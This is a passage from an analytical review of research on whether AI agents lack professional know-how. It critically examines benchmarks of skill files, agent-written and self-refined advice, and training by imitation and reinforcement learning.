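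A program in a file can do part of the agent's task, so the file may do more than teach the agent a rule or remind it of one.

### What skill files added in SkillsBench

The broadest test is SkillsBench, by Li and colleagues. Its June 2026 edition has 87 tasks in eight fields. They estimate that 53 would take a specialist one to four hours without AI, and that 28 would take longer. For each of 18 combinations of model and scaffold, they ran every task three times with files of written know-how and three times without. Automatic tests decided whether each run passed. The files come from public collections or the contributors' own experience, and Li and colleagues screened them for leaked answers. The task descriptions never mention which file to use.

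The files raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%, and removed about a quarter of the failures. All 18 combinations improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 points for Z.ai's GLM 5.1. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, which rose from 51.5% to 67.3% in the OpenHands scaffold.

These figures probably overstate what a typical firm would gain. Li and colleagues asked contributors for tasks that would be much easier with the files, and rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. They also chose good files, which average 10.1 on their own 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for the roughly two million they counted in public collections. The 16.6-point gain therefore measures how much good advice helps on tasks selected because advice helps. It can't be used to estimate what share of failures in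 professional work comes from missing know-how.

Even under these favourable conditions, agents failed about half of their attempts. Li and colleagues found that agents usually opened the files, so many failures happened after the agent had read suitable advice. Some agents may have been unable to apply it, as one would expect from Ryle's account of rules. Others may have made mistakes unrelated to the advice.

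On 13 tasks, the average pass rate fell when agents had the files. Li and colleagues read some of the transcripts and attribute the falls to files that prescribe one elaborate method with no simpler fallback. This is plausible, but chance alone could produce many of these falls, a problem Zhang warned about in counts of harmed tasks. Each task has 54 runs in each condition, so the largest fall, 7.4 points, amounts to four fewer passes, and some of the others amount to one.

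Short files also seemed to work better than long ones. Tasks with the shortest files gained 19 points, while those with the most exhaustive documentation gained 0.7. But only five tasks had exhaustive documentation, and they may have been hard to improve for other reasons. Shortening the long files and rerunning those five tasks would show whether length was the problem.

### What did the files supply?

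One SkillsBench task asks agents to find flood-risk stations from US Geological Survey measurements of river flow. Without the skill file, agents used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they passed one run in 54. The file specifies the Survey's standard distribution, the Log-Pearson Type III, and explains which software functions fit it. With the file, agents passed 68.5% of runs.

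Practitioners follow this convention and can easily write it down. Its effect on the score was very large, but the models may already have had it in their training data, where the standard method of a US government agency probably appears many times. Li and colleagues did not ask the models, separately from the task, which distribution American hydrologists use for floods. If a model had named the right one, that would have shown that it had the know-how but didn't use it in the task, and that the file worked as a reminder.

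Other files supplied things that are hardly know-how. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains, which averaged 67 points, and found that their files included working programs with sensible default settings, notes on oddities in the data, and the exact file format that the tests check. A working program spares the agent some steps, while a required format that no expert could infer from the request is closer to missing case information. Li and colleagues advise skill-file writers to focus on "verifier-facing detail an agent cannot infer", meaning details that the automatic tests check. Following this advice should raise benchmark scores, but it makes them a poorer measure of what professional expertise adds.

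The size of the gain varied widely between fields:

| Field | Points gained | Without files | With files | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
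| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to training data. They argue that models have seen a great deal of programming and much less about specialised procedures such as scientific signal processing, so a file on such a procedure adds more. But they did not measure how much training data covers each field, and the scores without files fit the explanation only loosely. Agents without files passed a larger share of the natural science tasks than of the software tasks. If they lacked scientific know-how, one might expect the reverse, unless the science tasks were easier in other ways. The fields also contain few tasks. In a field of 14, a 67-point gain on one task raises the average by almost five points.

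The scaffold affected the gains too. Without the files, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43.0% of runs in Anthropic's Claude Code and 42.1% in OpenHands. The files added 18.2 points in Claude Code but only 11.1 in OpenHands. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24.8 points in Google's own scaffold and 19.0 in OpenHands. Each pair used the same model and files, so the content of the files cannot explain the difference. Li and colleagues report that agents in some scaffolds acknowledge a file but don't use it. A small gain from written know-how is therefore weak evidence that the agent already had it.

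### Advice or a calculator?

Programs inside skill files matter even more in *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026), which covers investment management. Its 12 kinds of task include building a portfolio, checking it against a client's rules and extracting figures from company filings. Bek and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Across eight models, packages that combined expert instructions with financial programs raised the mean score from 0.366 to 0.528 (95% confidence interval for the gain 0.152 to 0.171). These figures exclude a ninth model, Phi-4, which ran out of turns and scored zero throughout.

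Bek and colleagues say their experiment held the tools fixed, but their own list of tools shows that only agents with the expert packages could run the financial programs. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of know-how with the effect of having those programs, and the results for individual tasks suggest that the programs account for much of the combined effect.

| Task | Without package | With package |
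|---|---|---|
| Finding the best portfolio, few constraints | 0.247 | 0.719 |
| Estimating losses in a market shock | 0.017 | 0.281 |
| Assessing the quality of a company's earnings | 0.436 | 0.535 |
| Turning a client's wishes into settings for a portfolio program | 0.803 | 0.872 |
| Extracting standard figures from filings | 0.681 | 0.678 |

To find the best portfolio, an agent must use a table of 900 numbers that describes how the returns of 30 shares move together. In pilot runs, Bek and colleagues saw that models had the right form of the calculation but corrupted the numbers when copying them into a tool. The package's programs receive the exact numbers directly. An agent without the package may have had the necessary knowledge but been unable to carry out the steps.

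Turning a client's wishes into settings requires no such calculation and is closer to professional interpretation. For example, the agent has to understand that a client who wants at most 5% in any one company is setting a limit on each holding. Agents without the package already scored 0.803, although the task included the program's documentation.

In describing how they produced the correct answers, Bek and colleagues name a function, optimize_portfolio, that is also among the tools they withheld from agents without packages. If the packages contained the same program, agents given them could have run the software that generated the answer key. Bek and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with particular calculation methods, and that other reasonable methods would give slightly different answers.

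Bek and colleagues also repeated the comparison on another scaffold, Hermes Agent, where the mean gain was 0.325. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.125 on the first scaffold and 0.490 on the second. They suggest that Hermes made the programs easier to call, which again suggests that the gain came from the programs rather than the advice. Like the first experiment, the second did not separate the effects of the documents and the programs, so it does not confirm that know-how was missing. They say that separating them would take four groups of agents, with the documents alone, the programs alone, both and neither, and they leave that test to future work.

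### When agents write their own files

An agent that has know-how but does not use it might do better if it first wrote the know-how down. Li and colleagues tested this on SkillsBench with two sessions for each task. In the first, an agent looked at the task and wrote skill files for it, but was told not to solve it. In the second, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those files.

| Model and scaffold | No files | Files the agent wrote | Files people wrote |
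|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Files the agents wrote themselves lowered the pass rate by between 8.1 and 11.5 points, while files in the same format written by people raised it by at least 18. Missing know-how could explain why the agents' files didn't help, since models that had the know-how could have written it down. The drop needs some other explanation, such as wrong advice in the files, because an agent with nothing useful to write should do about as well as an agent with no file.

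Much of what Li and colleagues found in a dozen transcripts has little to do with know-how. In ten of 12 runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the files, so those runs provide no evidence about the files' contents.

In Claude Code, the two sessions shared one run, so writing the files could use up time the second agent needed. One task was to export the parts of a 3D scene. The first agent produced a correct export while preparing its advice, but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before the second agent produced anything. This counted as a failure, although the model could evidently do the task.

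In other runs, the second agent did follow the advice, but the advice was wrong. For a task about a 3D scan, the first agent wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and supplied a program that converted them. The second agent ran the program without question and reported a mass a thousand times off. The human file warns against exactly this assumption, so the failure looks like missing know-how. The grader was also partly at fault, and ten days later the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well.

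The clearest success is also weak evidence. On a task about a web page, the agents' file led to a pass where the human file did not. But the first agent had worked inside the environment that the tests would later check, and its file served as an answer key by listing the exact parts of the page that needed fixing.

Li and colleagues chose these transcripts because the results were extreme, so the transcripts cannot show how common each problem was. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost more than 11 points even though their agents often ignored the files, and an unopened file cannot mislead an agent. A few runs were missing from the data, but counting them all as failures would explain at most about three points of Gemini's loss. The audit does not identify what else caused the losses.

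*FinSkillBench* includes a similar test in which agents wrote their own advice files. They scored 0.371 with the files and 0.366 without them. The agents opened the files in 97.7% of runs, so ignored files cannot explain the lack of improvement. However, they had to write the advice, read it back and finish the task within 12 turns, and they processed about twice as much text. Written advice also could not have replaced the financial programs. The result is consistent with missing know-how, but also with agents that had the know-how and lacked the tools to do the calculations.

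A researcher could test this idea properly by putting the agent's own advice directly into the prompt, giving the agent a separate budget for writing that advice, and comparing it with human advice delivered the same way. If only the human advice helped, the difference would have to come from its content.

### When agents can learn from their failures

Human experts rarely write good instructions on the first attempt. They watch a newcomer follow the instructions, see what goes wrong and revise. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent do the same. The agent starts from a generic skill file with no advice about the task, watches another agent use it, diagnoses the failures and rewrites the file, up to four times. Both agents run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

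On 83 SkillsBench tasks, agents passed 60.7% of runs with the refined files, 56.4% with the human files and 45.5% with no files. When agents simply wrote their own files beforehand, they passed 42.9%, a smaller loss relative to no files than Li and colleagues found.

The refining agent had a lot of help. For each training task, it could read transcripts of the failed attempts, the code of the automatic tests and a reference solution. In the 3D export task, for example, it saw that the individual parts passed the tests but the combined files failed. It then read the program that had produced the correct output and found how to assign each shape to a group and which coordinates to use. It wrote both rules into the skill file, along with a program that applies them. With the new file, the agent passed all five test runs.

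Both rules are useful know-how about exporting 3D scenes, but they came from the source of the correct answers, not from the model's memory. The 60.7% therefore shows that GPT-6 Luna can turn worked solutions and test results into written advice and then follow it, but not that the model had the know-how all along.

The comparison with people is also uneven. The people who wrote the human files worked independently of the benchmark, and Li and colleagues rejected files that gave away answers. Tao and colleagues had a separate AI reviewer reject files that were unusable, unopened or barely changed, but they do not list leaked answers as a reason for rejection. They also do not say how closely the training tasks resemble the 83 test tasks. If the tasks are very similar, some of the advice may amount to a solution.

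About three points of the refined files' 4.3-point lead come from five mathematics tasks, where scores were 92% with the refined files and 40% with the human files. The human files did better in natural science (67.1% to 57.1%), cybersecurity (68.6% to 51.4%) and finance (37.8% to 26.7%). In finance, scores were slightly lower with the refined files than with no files.

*SkillEvolver* (2026), an earlier system of this kind, had reported a much larger lead. Its automatically refined files reached 56.9% on SkillsBench, compared with 43.6% for human files and 29.9% for none. When Tao and colleagues ran the same method with GPT-6 Luna, it reached 54.5%, slightly below the human files in their test. Whether human or automatic advice scores higher evidently depends on the model and the set-up. Even in its own experiment, *SkillEvolver* did worse than the human files on about a quarter of tasks,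 typically those with highly specialised conventions.

Tao and colleagues' results also help identify the tasks where know-how was probably missing. On 13 tasks, the agent never passed without a file but passed at least 40% of runs with the human one. On these tasks, it passed only 1.5% of runs with files it wrote itself and 29.2% with the refined files. The model could not produce the needed advice unaided, and had only partial success when given the solutions to similar tasks. This group includes only tasks where the human files did well, so one or two lucky runs could exaggerate those files' benefit.

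A researcher could test how much the refining agent contributed from its own knowledge by hiding the tests and solutions and telling it only whether each attempt passed. Success under those conditions would be better evidence that the model already had the know-how. For a business, results from an agent that can see the tests and solutions may be more relevant. An accountancy firm, for example, could give the agent years of finished month-end accounts as worked solutions, though it would still need a reliable way to check each attempt.

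### Can anyone write down what experts cannot state?

Every skill file written by a human is limited to what its author thought to include and could put into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to recover some of the rest by studying what experts do.

Cho and colleagues' task was to reply to a child who has made a mistake in mathematics. They used 700 real tutoring conversations with pupils in the first to fifth grades. Each conversation ends with a mistake and comes with two replies, one from a novice tutor and one that an expert teacher would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they decide what to say and turned the interviews into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to set out the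 experts' thinking as a series of steps. For comparison, they also had it write one guide without seeing any conversations and another based on the conversations but limited to three steps.

Each guide was tested in two ways. First, GPT-4o used the guides to reply to mistakes in 122 other conversations. Then recruits with no experience of tutoring mathematics, about 90 for each guide and 99 without one, each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and also scored its own for sounding human.

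| Guide | GPT-4o's replies: points above no guide | Novices: points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| The experts' own explanation | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| By GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| By GPT-4o, from conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| By GPT-4o, from conversations, any form | 0.72 | −0.09 |

Novices who read the last guide scored about as well as the experts on the same mistakes. They did significantly better than novices who read the experts' own explanation, by about half a point on the ten-point scale.

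Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi, since the experts' behaviour revealed more than their explanations did. The guide's content suggests a more modest conclusion. Its advantage for novices was almost entirely in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The second of the guide's eight steps is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of novices' replies with this guide opened with a phrase such as "Good try". The experts' explanation mentions encouragement only as one option among ten.

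An expert tutor could easily have said "start with some praise", but the four experts apparently did not think to give it that prominence. This makes it relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. The study shows that a language model can recover advice that experts leave out or underemphasize, but not that the model put into words something nobody could have said.

The form of the guide also mattered. When GPT-4o had to fit its advice into three steps, novices did no better than with the experts' three-step explanation, although GPT-4o had drawn on the same conversations. Eight concrete steps may be easier for a beginner to follow than a scheme with two menus of ten options. A fair test would have an editor rewrite the experts' explanation in the same concrete style.

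The scores may also be unreliable. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of the replies, and their ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's on caring (a rank correlation of 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54). GPT-4o also scored its own best replies above those of the expert teachers. Its replies may have been better, or GPT-4o may give warmth and polish more weight than a good teacher would. Cho and colleagues found broadly similar results with other models, though not with the weaker Claude 3 Haiku. No pupil received these replies, so nobody knows whether they would have helped a child learn.

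The table's most informative row about what an agent lacks is the guide that GPT-4o wrote without any conversations. The guide contained only knowledge the model already had, yet it raised the quality of the model's replies by 0.43 points, almost as much as the experts' explanation did. Without a guide, GPT-4o tended to give the child the answer even though it had better teaching advice available, which is elicitation failure. Adding the conversations raised quality by a further 0.28 points. This gain came from the experts' example, though the model may already have had some of that knowledge and needed the example to identify what mattered.

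## Does training on realistic work close the gap?

Developers train a model by giving it finished work to copy, or tasks to attempt and a way of scoring its attempts. Nobody has to write down the know-how, as they would for a skill file.

An early sign that training on realistic work can capture working know-how came from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support workers for a large software company as it introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant was trained on real customer conversations and suggested replies that workers could use or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Novices and weaker workers gained the most, while the most skilled gained little. The weaker workers' messages also became more like those of the stronger ones. The economists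 suggest that the assistant was spreading the best workers' practices, some of them tacit.

Novices who paste in suggested replies will sound like the people who wrote the originals, so sounding like them is not, alone, strong evidence that the novices learnt anything. However, workers who had used the assistant were also more productive during outages, when it made no suggestions, than they had been before using it. A person judged every suggestion in this study, but an agent has to act on what it has learnt without that check.

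### How training changes a model

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of the tokens in a demonstration. For an agent, the demonstration is a trajectory, the recorded sequence of steps on one task. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), which describes a research agent, divides each step into a thought, an action such as a tool call, and an observation, which is whatever the tool returns. The model learns to produce the thoughts and actions, and the observations serve as context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the quantity that this training reduces:

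loss = −(1/T) × the sum, over t from 1 to T, of log P(y_t | the prompt and all earlier tokens),

where y_1 to y_T are the tokens that the model should produce. Suppose a bookkeeper's demonstration opens the supplier agreement right after a late credit note, and treat that step as a single token. If the model gives it a probability of 10%, it adds 2.3 to the sum. At 60%, it adds only 0.5. After enough demonstrations, the model tends to open the agreement whenever it sees a late credit note, although nobody has stated the rule. It copies bad habits in the same way. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* reports that even strong models' trajectories often contain repeated text, malformed tool calls and failures to retry after an error, which have to come out before training.

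Reinforcement learning works from the model's own scored attempts instead. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each score with the others:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the steps in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the steps in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four attempts at the March accounts meet two, two, two and four of a rubric's five criteria. The first three get an advantage of about −0.6 and the fourth gets about 1.7, so the model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the fourth. If all four attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

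A model trained by imitation learns from the expert's demonstrations, which can include habits the expert has never noticed. In reinforcement learning, the expert's knowledge comes in through the criteria, so the expert only has to describe good work, not how to produce it. An accountant who cannot explain how she senses that a set of accounts is too smooth can still write a criterion requiring the answer to flag a particular entry. The model then has to find its own way to meet the criterion, and it learns nothing from the criterion if none of its attempts meet it.

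### Imitating 78 demonstrations

In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) claim that an agent can learn a lot from very few demonstrations. They collected 60 requests from professional developers and researchers and generated 18 more from public software projects. Four doctoral students then worked through the requests with GPT-5, retrying each one until they succeeded. The resulting 78 trajectories average 42,400 tokens, or about 3.3 million in total, so the dataset is larger than the count suggests.

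Xiao and colleagues used them to fine-tune GLM-4.5, an openly available model. Its average score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long software and research tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%, which removed about half of its shortfall from 100%. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 programming trajectories from another source raised the score only to 47.8%. They conclude from this that careful selection of training data matters more than quantity.

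The gain on benchmarks other than AgencyBench was much smaller. The seven scores from those benchmarks rose from an average of 42.1% before training to 45.6% after it. Xiao and colleagues report a rise from 43.0% to 57.2%, but their averages include the AgencyBench results.

One likely reason is that the demonstrations closely resembled the test. The students and GPT-5 worked in SII CLI, a command-line scaffold that the agents also used on AgencyBench. Before training, GLM-4.5 did worse with this scaffold, averaging 42.1% on the outside benchmarks with it and 48.7% without it, so training may have mainly taught it how to work there. The tasks may also overlap. One request the paper gives as an example is for a browser version of the board game Gomoku, which is also one of AgencyBench's ten tasks. If that request was among the 78, the model was trained on a task it was later tested on.

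A mismatch in format could also explain why the larger datasets did so poorly. Training on two of them, with 260 and 7,610 trajectories, lowered GLM-4.5's score on AgencyBench to 29.2% and 36.7%. More practice seems unlikely to lower scores unless it was for a different set-up. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an openly released model, found that agents did substantially worse when tool calls had a different format in training than in use. It also found that fine-tuning on agent trajectories alone made agents worse at interacting, and that mixing in general instructions gave better results.

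No independent team appears to have replicated *LIMI*. *Learning to Act with Task Progress* (2026) provides related evidence from a much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters. After imitating 404 demonstrations by a stronger model, it completed 72.4% of unseen tasks, compared with 88.1% for its teacher. Doubling the demonstrations raised the smaller model's rate to 76.9%. Some of what imitation teaches is how to write a valid command. In another version of the training, with 98 demonstrations, about 99% of the agent's steps contained no action that the software could read, and the agent never succeeded.

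The demonstrations in all these experiments came wholly or partly from other AI models. They could teach a model GPT-5's working habits, but the experiments are a poor test of whether a model can learn tacit knowledge from human experts. Running *LIMI*'s model and the original GLM-4.5 on AgencyBench in an unfamiliar scaffold would show how much of the gain remains. Also running a version trained on demonstrations by experienced professionals would test whether their habits add anything to GPT-5's.

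### A simulated support desk

In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent by reinforcement learning against expert-written rubrics. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data and environments to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in showing that such training works.

Their environment, Corecraft, simulates the support desk of an online shop for computer parts. It contains more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including orders, warranty policies and rules about which parts fit together, and agents have 23 tools for searching and changing them. One criterion in a rubric might be that the reply identifies a power supply as too weak for the customer's graphics card. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. The best model that Mehta and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 30.8% of tasks, and GPT-5.2 passed 29.7%. They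 describe three typical failures:

- A customer asked about a fault in a monitor. GPT-5.2 searched the help articles for general advice on monitors and missed the right one. It should have looked up the order first, to find out which monitor the customer had bought.
- A task called for every November order of one product. GPT-5.2 ran a search that returns at most ten results and got exactly ten, going back only to 18 November. It reported these as the full list without requesting the next page.
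- Claude Opus 4.6 had to price a computer. It added up the prices of the parts and never used the product search, which would have shown whether the shop sold the same computer ready-built for less.

A competent support worker would avoid these mistakes out of habit, so they look like missing know-how. The second mistake is more likely to be elicitation failure, because GPT-5.2 had set the limit of ten itself. Asking it separately whether a list capped at ten is complete when it has ten entries would settle this. The third is harder to classify, because a model might not have learned that shops often sell ready-built computers for less than their parts.

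Mehta and colleagues then trained a different model, Z.ai's GLM 4.6, in one pass (an "epoch") through 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. A language model scored each final reply by the share of criteria it met. The researchers tested the trained model on 150 held-out Corecraft tasks and on outside benchmarks.

| Test | Before training | After training | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Corecraft tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% | 11.4 |
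| BFCL Parallel (making several tool calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service for a shop) | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks across 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 |

Training removed about 15% of the failures on Corecraft, half of those on BFCL Parallel, a quarter on τ²-Bench Retail and 8% on Toolathlon.

The held-out tasks take place in the same shop as the training tasks, with the same tools and policies, so some of the 11-point gain may come from familiarity with the shop. That familiarity cannot explain the gain on Toolathlon, where tasks include managing software deployments and grading coursework. Practice with computer parts doesn't teach the model how to do either, so it must have improved at something more general.

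Mehta and colleagues compared runs from before and after training, and saw the trained model put steps in the right order more often, apply date limits more accurately and write more complete replies. In one task, the model had to find orders placed within 30 days after a support ticket. The untrained model compared the dates inconsistently, while the trained one checked each order against both limits. The untrained model could evidently compare dates already, but this example was chosen to illustrate the improvement, so we can't tell from it how often inconsistency was the problem. The trained model also took more steps per task on Toolathlon (33.2 compared with 27.9), which may account for part of its gain there.

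The search, pagination and tool-choice mistakes came from other models, and the paper does not show whether GLM still makes them after training. It also does not separate the effect of realism from the effect of training in general. Mehta and colleagues credit the environment's quality, diversity and realism, but they leave training on simpler or less realistic versions to future work.

### Could the untrained model already do the tasks?

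Researchers can test whether training added an ability or made an existing one more reliable by measuring the untrained model's pass@k, which is its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries. The value of k should be large enough to catch rare successes.

Mehta and colleagues come closest to this on Toolathlon, where they ran all 108 tasks three times. After training, the model solved 19 tasks every time, up from 10, and 38 at least once, up from 32. The 32 tasks that the untrained model solved within three tries exceed the roughly 28 that the trained model solved in an average run. Much of the gain therefore looks like greater reliability. The six extra tasks could reflect new abilities, but three tries are too few to tell, because a model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each try will fail all three 86% of the time.

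Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the test with far more tries in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models on mathematics, programming and image reasoning tasks before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as matching a known answer or passing software tests, decides whether an attempt succeeds.

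The trained models did better on a single try, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the untrained models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of math problems, one untrained model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the single-try success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries steadily fell.

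An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate on a single try rises from 6% to 45%. Given 256 tries, however, the untrained model is almost certain to solve both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

Yue and colleagues also checked that the untrained models were not just guessing. For 24 of the 25 hardest problems that an untrained model solved in one mathematics set, at least one of its attempts contained correct reasoning. The untrained model also assigned a fairly high probability to solutions written by the trained one. The researchers conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ways of reasoning. By contrast, a model that had copied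 the reasoning of a stronger one, a process called distillation, solved more problems than the untrained model at every number of tries.

Several later papers dispute the general conclusion. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a family of programming puzzles that a small model never fully solved in 128 tries, but after reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can learn to combine small steps it can already do into long solutions it could not produce before. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), the range of solvable problems may shrink early in training and widen if training continues, so the length of training could explain some of the disagreement. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the question unresolved but suggests that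 training sharpens what a model can already do and may add new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

The reply most relevant to professional work concerns agents. Yue and colleagues did not test agents, but they suggested that many rounds of interaction with an environment might give different results. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) varied the number of tries and the number of rounds in which an agent could use its tools. On tasks that required combining several steps, the trained agent's lead grew as the number of tries increased, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Imitation with the same training data reduced the range of tasks the agent could solve. This seems to contradict the result for distillation, but copying a much stronger model may add more than copying ordinary demonstrations.

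Neither side's evidence settles what happened in Corecraft, because nobody has reported giving the untrained GLM 4.6 hundreds of tries at those tasks. Even if it succeeded, it might have guessed correctly without knowing the conventions. Suppose a set of accounts contains ten unusual credit notes, each of which could belong to either of two months, and an agent that knows none of the conventions picks at random. It gets all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts, so it has a 62% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 tries. It would then pass the pass@k test, which counts the task as one it could already do. Yet if training then makes it book all ten correctly every time, it has learnt ten conventions.

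Reading the reasoning behind the rare successes, as Yue and colleagues did, helps rule out luck. An agent that had the know-how would give the right reason for booking a note in March, while a lucky one would give a poor reason or none. This check matters more for professional tasks than for mathematics, because many of their decisions have only a few plausible options.

### Do the gains transfer?

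Testing the agent on different work can also help show what training changed. If it learnt the conventions of one setting, it should improve mainly in that setting, whereas greater care or better tool use should help in other work too. Trinh and colleagues saw a gain spread in this way when they trained a model to ask about gaps in database tasks and its questions about software also improved.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small agents in one environment and tested them in four others. The table shows results for the larger of their two models, which has 7 billion parameters.

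| Training environment | Points gained there | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | 14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | 47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (a simple grid world) | 21.8 | −3.2 |

The average gain was 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere. For the smaller model, it was 51 points and 3.3.

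Some useful transfer doesn't show up in these averages. The agent trained on SearchQA improved by 18.5 points on WebShop. Before training, it tended to paste the customer's whole request into the search box. Afterwards, it searched for the key details and picked the right product from the results. It learnt this without any practice in shopping. GPT-5.2 failed to do something similar for the Corecraft customer with the faulty monitor.

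Training can also teach habits that hurt performance in other environments. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, which most of the other environments do not. After training on BabyAI, the agent's score on WebShop fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's dependence on the list. An agent trained in a simulated office could come to rely on something the simulation always provides, such as a complete customer record. However, none of the five environments involves professional work, and the models are far smaller than GLM 4.6, so the size of the transfer may differ for a leading model.

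Training in many environments might prevent such dependence. In *AGENTMERCURY*, Jeong and Yoon (2026) automatically generated 4,783 simulated businesses across 14 industries and 50 countries, each with its own software services, records and rules. They checked an agent's work mainly by inspecting the database after it finished. Reinforcement learning on tasks in these businesses raised the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 12.3% to 15.7% on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a separate test of office work. The larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved from 24.8% to 28.1%.

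The small model improved much more at mathematics than at office work. Its score on the 2026 edition of AIME, an American school competition, rose from 45.9% to 56.0%. Training on business tasks removed about 19% of its failures in mathematics but only 4% of its failures in office work. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in difficulty, but the result is odd if the training mainly taught business know-how. Jeong and Yoon think the training taught reusable skills such as keeping track of changes and satisfying constraints. There may also be a simpler reason, which is that the share of answers that ran past the length limit fell considerably during training. A model that finishes more of its answers will score higher on almost any test.

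A comparison group could separate these explanations. If the same model improved as much on EnterpriseOps-Gym after the same amount of reinforcement learning on puzzles, the business content would have added little. Transfer alone is also weak evidence that the experts' contribution mattered in Corecraft, where Mehta and colleagues credit expert-written tasks for the gains elsewhere, because training on automatically generated businesses produced such gains too.

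### Training compared with written advice

If an agent needs only a few general habits, a page describing them should help nearly as much as training. In *CRMWeaver*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared written advice with training for a small model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks involving a company's customer records. The advice consisted of short guidelines that a stronger model had drawn from its own solutions to similar tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B first to imitate nearly 3,000 successful trajectories by GPT-4.1, then with reinforcement learning on 3,500 questions with known answers.

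| Set-up | Average score, sales to businesses |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 19.9 |
| Guidelines only | 23.7 |
| Guidelines and imitation | 49.2 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, no guidelines | 54.5 |
| All three | 55.6 |

The guidelines alone added 3.8 points, and adding imitation raised the score by another 25.5. This fits Ryle's view that a learner gains more from practice than from a description of the method. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of practice, because the guidelines and trajectories came from different models and differed in content. The trajectories also taught the model how to format its tool calls, which a few lines about the workflow would not.

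The trained model's strengths reflect what it had practised. Much of its training data consisted of questions that required following links between database records, and the model scored 73.0 on database tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.6. It scored 27.3 on tasks about complying with company policy, the lowest of the eight models compared. A firm that trained an agent on its transaction records could likewise get one that processes records quickly but still misapplies the firm's rules.

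Jeong and Yoon also compared advice with training when the task was to design a simulated business from a short brief. The test had 30 briefs, and a design counted as a success only if it passed 12 automatic checks, including one for whether its rules connected different services correctly.

| Model | Brief only | Brief and written recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Four leading models, average | 78.3% | 77.5% |
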